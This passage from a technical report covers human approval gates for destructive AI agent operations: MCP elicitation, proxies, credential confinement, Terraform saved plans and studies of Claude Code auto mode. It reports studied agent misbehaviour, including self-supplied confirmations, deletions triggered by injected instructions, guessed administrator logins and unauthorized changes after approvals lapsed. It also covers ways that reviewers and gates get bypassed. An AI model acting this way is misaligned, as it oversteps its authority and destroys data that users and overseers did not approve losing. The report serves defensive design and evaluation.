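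A tool server can also ask the user a question through the host application, a feature MCP calls elicitation. The server holds the database connection, so it can count the rows that a DELETE would remove and include the number in the question. But it does not receive the whole conversation, so it cannot show the user what they originally asked for.

The answer can be accept, decline or cancel. Cancel covers a user closing the window without choosing or a browser page failing to load, according to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). A server that deletes data should treat cancel as a refusal, although the specification leaves that to the developer. The specification also lets a server send the user to a web page outside the host application. In that case, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, and a server that treated it as approval of the deletion would delete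 the data before the user had read anything.

Elicitation works only if the host application supports it. The specification requires servers to handle a host that cannot process the question, but it does not require them to refuse the operation. A developer who wants the tool to work everywhere has a reason to let the operation proceed without approval.

### Proxies, migration pipelines and cloud APIs

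A database proxy forwards statements from clients to the database. It covers every client that connects through it, including scripts the agent has written, and it can check the target database and the number of matching rows. The approver sees `DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2024-01-01'` without the request that led to it, unless the agent sends the reason along. The statement also may not show what it will do. `SELECT purge_old_orders();` looks like a read-only query, but it may call a stored function that deletes rows. If nobody is available to approve a statement, the proxy usually has to refuse it and let the agent try again after approval, because database clients time out and an open transaction may be holding locks.

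A team can also place a proxy earlier, between the host application and the tool server. If the proxy reads only the headers of each message, it may have little information to act on. Model Context Protocol lets a server copy selected inputs into headers so that network equipment can route the call without reading its body. In the specification's example, a tool that runs SQL copies the database's region into a header but not the SQL statement, so the proxy could tell which region a call targets but not whether it runs a SELECT or a DROP.

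In a migration pipeline, an automated system tests each migration and then applies it to one environment after another. A team can require a person's approval before the production step. This suits structural changes, because the approver can read the file that contains the DROP or ALTER, and an overnight delay seldom does any harm. The file does not show how many rows the change will affect, so the team may want to run the migration on a recent copy of the data first. The pipeline has no control over an agent that connects directly to the database and runs the same ALTER.

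Requests to delete servers, storage volumes and provider-managed backups go to the cloud provider's API, so a database proxy would not have stopped PocketOS's loss. The provider checks whether the credential permits the action and then normally carries it out. Some services offer deletion protection, a setting that makes every delete request fail until someone turns it off. This helps only if the agent's credential cannot change the setting. Teams that want a person to approve deletions generally have to build that step, for example as a small service that alone holds the deletion credential and uses it only after someone approves.

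Approval gates closer to the target system cover more programs but have less information about the user's purpose. A prompt or hook in the host is therefore better for judging whether an operation matches the request, while a proxy or API restriction is better for stopping operations that bypass the host. Both depend on keeping the agent from credentials that would let it bypass them.

### How MCP divides the responsibility

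MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that host applications show confirmation prompts, but it does not enforce either. Server developers can support human approval in two ways, through elicitation and through annotations.

An annotation is a label that the server attaches to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The host can use it to decide whether to prompt. The specification's default is that an unlabeled tool may destroy data, but hosts vary in how strictly they follow this default, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in a blog post. The post also says that annotations "aren't enforcement". A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so hosts have to distrust annotations from servers they have no reason to trust.

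Annotations are also too coarse for SQL. An annotation applies to the whole tool, not to each call, so `execute_sql` has the same annotation whether the statement reads one order or drops the table. A host that relies on the annotation must either ask for approval before every SELECT or run every DROP without approval.

Because the work is divided this way, developers on each side can assume that the other side asks for approval. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions, which Yao and colleagues quote. A server for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, has confirmation rules, but by default they let the operation proceed if the host cannot relay a question. On the other side, many SDK developers leave approval to whoever builds the application.

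The study describes a database server whose tool for dropping a database uses elicitation to ask the user for confirmation, but goes ahead without asking if the host does not support elicitation. Four of the hosts in the study (the coding assistant Cline, the chat application LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel) neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP tool calls by default. On any of these hosts, with default settings, a call to the tool drops the database without asking the user, even though the server's developer wrote a confirmation step.

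### What servers and hosts do by default

To find out how common this is, Yao and colleagues read the source code of both sides. For the servers, they sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry: the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A program searched these for tools whose name, description, label or code suggested a destructive effect. Two AI models then independently classified 366 of the flagged tools, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers judged 269 destructive on that basis. Their definition of destructive includes sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands, as well as deletion.

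| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but proceeds if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The split between the top two rows is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for the first. The search program missed most destructive tools, so the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and used the results to correct the estimate. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the form of confirmation in 58. The checkers found some of the "destructive" actions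 reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project, so the sample somewhat overstates how many tools need a gate.

When a model can supply the confirmation itself, it is usually an extra input such as `confirm=true`. The server rejects a call without it, and the model resends the call with it. In the study's live tests of deletions the user wanted, one model included the input in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without asking the user. In another test, the researchers hid an instruction in a list of notes to delete one called "tax records 2025", which the user had not mentioned. One of five inexpensive models never tried, but the other four deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs. Even when the hidden text did not mention `confirm=true`, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. The rate for leading models may differ, but any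 model that attempts the deletion can also set the input.

Few servers use elicitation to ask the user for confirmation, and most of the tools that use it can still run without a person's answer. The researchers found 168 destructive tools, in 19 repositories, that prompt the user by default. When the host cannot relay the prompt, 38 of these tools do not run, 30 run without confirmation, and 100 accept confirmation from the model instead.

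The study's hosts are 41 popular open-source projects, 25 applications and 16 agent SDKs. AI coding agents traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation, and a second agent from a different company repeated the work for 20 hosts and got the same results. Only seven hosts prompt the user before ordinary calls, among them VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Codex CLI decides based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to an AI model. The other 32 hosts, 16 of the applications and all 16 SDKs, have no approval step by default.

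This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that 15 of 21 production systems have run-time approval. They counted products that offer approval, whereas Yao and colleagues checked whether it is on by default. Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option, and five more have a general pre-call hook that a developer could use for approval. In all twelve, the developer has to turn approval on.

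### How often neither side asks

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. No approval was enforced in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, or in 74.9% with all 41 hosts. Most of this is due to the host's default. On hosts without an approval step, the server prompted the user in only 3.3% of pairs, so the 60.7% figure is close to the share of applications that never prompt (16 of 25, or 64%).

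The choice of hosts therefore strongly affects the result. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. This is close to the 47.4% expected if the seven added no unapproved pairs (60.7% × 25 ÷ 32). The researchers classified these products from their documentation because they could not read the code. The figures also count each host equally, however many people use it, and each pair once, however often anyone calls the tool, so they do not measure the share of real deletions that run without approval.

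The study also calculated what would happen if one side changed its defaults. The figures below are for the 25 open-source applications.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
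| Every host prompts unless the tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would change little, because most servers never ask a question for the host to relay.

Prompting for every tool without a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label would reduce the number of destructive pairs that run without approval from 607 to 54 out of 1,000. The remaining 54 involve tools that are labeled as safe but do something destructive. These figures cover only tools that the search program flagged. If the tools it missed are included, at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 hosts would still run unapproved.

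The drawback is more prompts. Out of 1,000 pairs in which the search program flagged a harmless tool as suspicious, the number that interrupt the user would rise from 325 to 826. More prompts can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they face many requests, and the calculation doesn't account for whether users read them. Server developers could reduce the number by labeling harmless tools correctly, since many of these prompts would appear only because a label is missing. But a wrong label can do more damage when a host relies more on labels to skip prompts.

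If every destructive tool refused to run without a person's answer, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% would end in a refusal because most hosts do not relay the question. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the refusal would be pointless because the user would already have approved the call in the host's own prompt, which the server cannot detect. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers refuse only when nobody has asked the user. Servers would then depend on that declaration being true, much as hosts now depend on servers' labels.

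## Tying an approval to one exact operation

A person can approve an operation and still have no control over what the agent runs. Suppose an employee of the online shop approves `DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2024-01-01'`. The approval can fail to protect the shop's data in four ways:

- The agent holds a credential that permits deletion, so it can run this statement, or a different one, without waiting for an answer.
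- The operation changes after the approval. If the employee approved a script by its name, for example, the agent may edit the script before running it.
- The data changes. The condition matched 300 orders when the employee looked, but a colleague has since imported ten years of orders from an older system.
- The agent uses the approval again, a week later or on another database.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for three AI agent products. Each describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a product do something an approval or policy did not cover. In 12 of them, the approval was too loose from the start, for example because the prompt showed only part of the command. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script.

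Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when an approval lapses during a task. The prompt permitted changes only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the unauthorized change in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. With a notice, they did so in 0 and 1, though two open-weight models improved less. These results suggest that the system that makes the change should check the approval, because it can access current information whether or not anyone notifies the model. They do not show disobedience, since the agents often had no way of knowing that the approval had lapsed.

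### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the login session used to carry it out. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent may now hold the credential while a person reviews the change somewhere else. They propose credential confinement, in which only a separate component, the commit adapter, holds the credential for the irreversible action. The agent can ask the adapter to act but has no other way to perform the operation.

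Coding agents on a developer's own computer often don't meet this requirement. Claude Code and Cursor can restrict access to files and the network, but the terminal commands they run can typically access the user's credentials, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues.

An agent may also try a different login when its own credential lacks the permission it needs. Kaya and colleagues told agents to remove a staging table, but the agents' credential did not allow them to drop it. In 127 of 288 trials, the agent guessed an administrator name, such as `admin` or `root`, and tried to log in with it. The databases refused every attempt, but some could have succeeded if an administrator account had a default password.

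A team can confine a credential by having the system issue a short-lived token for one operation to the adapter alone. The team can also use network rules to block the agent from reaching the database directly, or run the agent in a sandbox that allows no outside communication except requests to the adapter.

GitHub uses a similar separation in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that has no access to secrets and can only read from GitHub. Its proposed changes go into a buffer. After the agent exits, other programs remove forbidden content and enforce limits, such as at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. Separate jobs with write permission then carry out the remaining changes. This separation makes human approval enforceable, but a team still has to require it, because some configurations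 publish content or merge code automatically, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains.

### The four conditions of Guarded Commits

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the adapter looks for a matching decision in a ledger, a log where entries can be added but not changed. It runs the operation only if four conditions hold.

1. The right approval was on the path the workflow took. A workflow can branch. The shop might send ordinary orders to the sales manager and orders under a legal hold to a lawyer, and the manager's approval then doesn't cover the lawyer's branch. Trusted software records the path, because a model could misreport it.
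2. The decision used the right rules and records. When a request starts, the system notes the current version of the approval policy and the entries in the ledger, and the decision has to rest on those.
3. The operation is the one the person approved. The ledger stores a hash, a short code computed from the content, and any edit to the content produces a different code. If the approver corrects the proposal, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the correction and the result, and only the result may run.
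4. Any reused or automatic decision qualifies. Reuse requires the same policy version, matching evidence and an earlier reviewer whose authority is still valid. The system also has to write a new entry for the current operation. If the policy allows an automatic rule to decide in place of a person, that rule's own checks must pass.

A weakness of the second condition is that the adapter applies the policy that was in force when the request began. If the shop tightens a rule while the request is pending, the stricter rule doesn't apply to it. Santos-Grueiro's design checks that the approval is still valid when the change is made. But if one service manages approvals and another holds the data, a withdrawn approval still works in that design until it expires.

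An attacker who controls the agent can block operations but can't forge an approval. This guarantee fails if the attacker controls the adapter, the ledger or the software that checks the workflow.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the record format by replaying 271,035 public traces of past human decisions. All 252,386 traces with stored content produced the same hash again, confirming that the system can rebuild what it recorded. They also calculated what would have happened if the system had skipped a review whenever it found an earlier decision on matching evidence. The percentages below are shares of all traces.

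| Past decisions | Traces | Reviews skipped | Reused decision differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, the reused decision differed from the person's in about 38% of the skipped reviews. An automatic rule that skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk translations did worse, differing from the person's decision in about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since two careful people may edit a translation differently. But the results are a good reason not to reuse approvals for deletions, where a wrong match can destroy the data.

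The replay does not measure how well the design stops unauthorized operations. None of the three sets of traces is about deleting data or includes proof of the reviewers' authority. In a separate test, the software that checks workflow plans classified all 999 artificial plans correctly, but the researchers had written both the plans and the faults in them. They did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter, and they did not compare the design with an approval system already in use.

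### A worked deletion

The following example uses the shop's PostgreSQL database, and all its numbers are invented. An employee asks an agent to delete orders placed before 2024. The agent has a read-only credential and sends this proposal to the component that holds the deletion credential:

```
DELETE FROM shop.orders WHERE placed_on < '2024-01-01';
```

The component runs a read-only count with the same condition and gets 12,418 rows. It does this itself, because the agent might have counted in another database or misreported the result. It then builds the approval page.

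Payment systems face a similar problem. European rules require an online payment service to show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authorization is valid only for that amount and payee, according to FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020). OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, calls this principle "What You See Is What You Sign" in its *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*. For the deletion, the component has to display the same text that it will run, not the agent's summary.

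| Item | What the approver sees | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The full DELETE, with its date | A missing or wrong condition |
| Environment | Production, server db-1, database `shop` | A cleanup meant for staging |
| Row count | 12,418 of 96,305 orders | A condition that matches far too much |
| Sample rows | The five oldest, the five newest and ten at random | Orders that someone still needs |
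| Recovery plan | Backup from 2 a.m. today, in a separate account; about 40 minutes to restore | A deletion that nobody could reverse |

A small sample can easily miss a rare problem. If 41 of the 12,418 orders were in dispute, ten random rows would include at least one of them about 3% of the time. Adding a count of orders by status would show all 41.

The employee's manager approves at 3 p.m., and the component stores a record in a table that the agent can't change:

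```
approval         731
operation_hash   9c41e7...   # statement, server, database, login
expected_rows    12418
approved_by      sales manager
expires_at       15:30
status           unused
```

When the agent asks for the deletion to go ahead, the component follows these steps:

```
begin transaction
read approval 731 and lock it

if status is not "unused", or the time is past expires_at,
   or hash(operation) differs from operation_hash:
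       roll back and refuse

set status to "used"
rows = run the DELETE

if rows differs from expected_rows:
       roll back
       set status to "void" in a new transaction
       refuse and report the new count

commit
```

Suppose a colleague imports 27 old orders at 3:10 p.m. and the agent asks for the deletion at 3:15. The DELETE now matches 12,445 rows, so the component rolls it back. The manager can then review a new request with the updated count.

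The component marks the approval as used in the same transaction as the deletion, so a status of "used" means that the deletion took effect, even if the connection breaks during the commit. Santos-Grueiro's design likewise combines the use of a single-use permission with the change it permits. *Agenra* (2026), a language for defining what agents may do, also limits an approval to one call with exact arguments, but treats it as used even if the tool fails. This requires another prompt after a harmless failure, but it prevents an agent from reusing the approval to repeat an operation that may already have partly run.

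The hash and the row count leave some gaps:

- The number of rows can stay the same while the rows change. If one old order disappears and another arrives, the count is still 12,418. The component can also store a hash of the order numbers and compare it with the numbers that the DELETE returns. Including each order's status in that hash would catch an order that has gone into dispute since the approval.
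- A condition such as "older than two years" matches different orders each day, although its text and hash stay the same. The statement should contain a fixed date.
- The database's row count covers only the `orders` table. If deleting an order also deletes its payments, the component has to count those separately.

This procedure depends on rollback. If the database can't roll back a statement, such as DROP TABLE on MySQL, the component would have to make every comparison before running it and keep other programs from changing the table in the meantime.

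### Saved plans in Terraform

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers, databases and networks, applies the same principle. A team describes the infrastructure it wants in configuration files. The command `terraform plan -out=tfplan` compares those files with what exists and saves a list of changes, including deletions. A person can inspect the list with `terraform show tfplan`. When someone runs `terraform apply tfplan`, Terraform makes only the changes in that list, according to HashiCorp.

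If the team does not save the plan, a later `terraform apply` calculates a new one, which may differ from the one the reviewer saw. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* therefore recommends rechecking the final plan before applying it. It also warns that a saved plan may contain passwords in readable form, so a team should send approvers the displayed list of changes and keep the file in protected storage.

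Terraform can detect some changes made after the review. It keeps its own record of the infrastructure, called the state, and gives each new version a higher serial number. A saved plan contains the serial number of the state it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the latest state has a different number, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

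This check misses changes made outside Terraform. If a plan deletes a database server, new orders saved on that server don't change the serial number, so the plan stays valid. The check also assumes that the state file is correct. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent that deleted DataTalks.Club's database was working from an outdated one.

A saved plan doesn't ensure that a person approves the operation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the plan file as the approval and doesn't ask for confirmation. An agent with a write credential could therefore create a plan and apply it immediately. To prevent this, a team can give the agent a read-only credential for planning and keep the write credential in a pipeline that waits for a person's approval. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes planning with read-only credentials, but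 warns that Terraform can't check whether the two credentials are for the same account. It also recommends allowing only one open plan at a time, so that an approval for one plan can't be applied to a later one by mistake.

HashiCorp's hosted HCP Terraform service never applies a saved plan without confirmation, even if the team has set other runs to apply automatically. It discards the plan if the state changes first, and may discard it after a few weeks without confirmation, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*. A few weeks is a long time to leave a deletion awaiting confirmation, so a team may want to set a shorter limit in its own pipeline.

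### Who may approve

An approver needs to know what the data is used for and have the authority to accept its loss. A database administrator can tell that the DELETE is valid, but the sales manager is more likely to know that the accountants still use orders from 2023. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for data deletion. Depending on the risk, stricter approval can require several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

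GitHub requires a second person's approval in one common case. When someone asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, for a pull request in a repository that requires approvals, that person can approve the result, but GitHub says the approval does not count toward the required number. Such a rule is useful because the requester may share the agent's mistake. An employee who believes the agent is connected to staging will probably read the approval page with that belief in mind.

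A second approver also causes delay and may not understand the request as well as the requester does. A reasonable compromise is to let requesters approve operations that affect only their own data, and to require someone else's approval when other people rely on the data. The largest deletions could require two approvals, but Bindschaedler and colleagues' design handles only one decision per gate. They leave open how to ensure that several reviewers are independent.

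The agent must not be able to act as the approver. If it controls the employee's browser, it could click the approve button itself, so approval should require a step the agent can't perform, such as a confirmation on the employee's phone. The record should also show whether a person or a model approved. On GitHub, a team can let Copilot's code review submit approvals that count toward the required number. This is off by default, and a new change to the code cancels Copilot's approval, just as it would a person's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

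### Timeouts, batches and emergencies

An approval gate needs two time limits, one for how long a request can wait for a response and one for how long an approval stays valid. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, and normally blocking the operation if they don't respond either. An approval's expiry should depend on how quickly the data changes. Half an hour may suit a busy orders table, while approval to remove an unused server can remain valid until the next day.

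Approving operations in batches reduces the number of prompts. If an agent proposes deleting old rows from six tables, the approver can review all six statements on one page, and the component can store a hash and a count for each. The component should run them in one transaction if a partial result would leave the data inconsistent. A standing approval, unlike a batch, covers operations that nobody has seen yet. AWS advises limiting a standing approval to a specific command, kind of input or resource, keeping it revocable, and either excluding high-risk operations or asking for confirmation again at intervals. The shop could permit a monthly deletion of abandoned carts older than 90 days, up to 5,000 at a time, and require a person's approval for anything larger.

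In an emergency, such as a full disk at 3 a.m., the approver may be asleep. The team can keep an emergency credential for a person on duty to unlock and use. Using it automatically alerts colleagues, and the team changes the password afterwards. The agent can still write the statement and count the rows it would affect, but the person runs the statement. If the agent could declare an emergency, it could bypass approval by mistake, because a model that misreads the situation could also misjudge its urgency. Often the person can avoid an urgent deletion by adding disk space.

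The component should fail closed, unlike the tool servers that proceed when they can't reach a user. It should refuse the operation whenever it can't confirm an approval, including when the ledger is down or the approval page doesn't load. Terraform does this when a team turns off its interactive questions with `-input=false`. The operation fails unless there is a saved plan or an explicit setting to skip approval. However, failing closed means that an outage of the approval service blocks every gated deletion, including any that a customer has a legal right to. The shop therefore has to monitor the service and repair it as promptly as it would repair the checkout, or employees will have a good reason to work around it.

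## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous commands

Even a well-built approval gate fails if the approver accepts a dangerous command. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a test of how often that happens in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

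The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. This Claude Code setting replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action. The reviewer blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
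| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. Under these conditions, adding a routine human approval prompt after an automated reviewer achieves almost nothing unless the person contributes something other than a second reading of the same command.

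### Approval fatigue

People in the tester study showed signs of approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the commands.

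Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none. Awareness may not be the cause, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. But the finding gives little support to the idea that warning developers about past accidents will fix the problem. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

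### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. It is hard to tell from this figure alone how carefully they read the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know which commands were dangerous, as they did in the tester study.

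The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If users objected to each action 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would object to something in 39% of plans with 16 actions. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a design they dislike. The 39% figure shows that users are willing to refuse when a request describes the work as a whole, but not that they would notice a dangerous deletion in a plan.

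### Weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits commercially when agents run longer without interruption. The tester study is still fairly well designed, because every tester faced a dangerous command and Anthropic recorded their answers.

Its main weakness is that the testers did not work on their own projects. An employee who has spent two years with the shop's database has more to lose from a bad command and is more likely to recognize the name of a production server. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and an automated reviewer is more likely to catch those than a command that is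 dangerous only because of something the user knows.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It included only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Damage such as deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity. Harm at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

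Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the way the system flags them could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, five of which cause serious harm, and the system flags all five. If it flags 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.25% and 2.5%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Nothing indicates that this happened, but percentages of flagged sessions can't rule it out. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Many users in manual mode have saved allow-rules, so some of the harmful commands may have run without a request for approval.

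Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it does not claim that the results cover every case.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
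2. File edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands and calls to external tools. A fast check answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

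The automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs so that hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the reviewer. These removals also hide useful facts. If an employee types "clean up the old orders" and the agent sends a DELETE for everything before 2024, the reviewer can tell that nobody mentioned 2024, but it can't see an earlier query result showing that the condition matches 48,210 orders.

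The default settings contain more than 20 rules that block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. A general request does not count as permission for every way of fulfilling it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

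When the automated reviewer blocks an action, it returns the reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the process rather than letting the action run. The fallback makes sense because repeated blocks suggest that the agent is pursuing something it should not. But the fallback may return the user to approving actions one at a time late in a long session, when the testers caught the fewest dangerous commands.

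Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository.

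Anthropic has since changed the automated reviewer so that it receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used the findings to strengthen it. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so neither figure estimates how often auto mode misses an ordinary mistake.

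### Independent tests of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, academic researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate on tasks where the danger is hard to see in the command. They wrote 128 requests for work such as cleaning up files and managing servers. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which items to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. "Clean up the old orders" is ambiguous in the same way. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorization.

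Some of the misses were actions that the automated reviewer never saw. File edits inside the project made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, and auto mode lets these run without review. In cleanup tasks, where it missed 92.9%, agents often found the expected command unavailable and instead edited a file that recorded the state of a system. But the reviewer also did poorly on the 160 actions it evaluated, missing 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous. They tested auto mode in April 2026, before some of Anthropic's improvements.

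A command's harmful effect can also be hidden in a file it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks under auto mode. In a related case, the user asked for a database migration with the command `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. The command's text gave no grounds for blocking it, because the user had requested exactly that command.

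The researchers then replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, Caper, and kept everything else in Claude Code the same. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a model a list of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. Using Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. The model blocked `make migrate`, for example, because the list showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

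Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model and the agent on a Chinese one, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. Caper can't undo effects outside its isolated copy. It could protect a database file in a project folder, but not the shop's production database on another server. For that database, a transaction that waits for approval before committing provides similar evidence.

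*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many unnecessary actions auto mode would permit. The study used 97 everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment, and generated tool calls that the tasks did not need. When the calls were weighted by the harm they could do, auto mode allowed 30% of them, while four research systems in their basic setups allowed about 8% to 13%. Auto mode also refused the fewest legitimate calls, at most 2.5% of a shared subset, compared with 5% to 40% for the others. It appears to have been set up to interrupt less and permit more, which is defensible for routine coding but a poor choice for production data.

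Sharma and colleagues had to instruct the agent to make each call, and they did so in the system prompt, the background text that the developer supplies. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they tried. Auto mode treats the user's words as evidence of permission, so it gives little protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing.

### Choosing which actions reach a person

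An automated reviewer can also decide whether to ask a person, which uses the model to reduce prompts without giving it the final decision on every risky action. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that works this way. The developer labels each type of action by whether it is irreversible:

- Always: uploading a file, for example. The user must approve it.
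- Maybe: clicking a button, for example. A model judges whether this particular click needs the user's approval.
- Never: scrolling a page, for example. It runs without a prompt.

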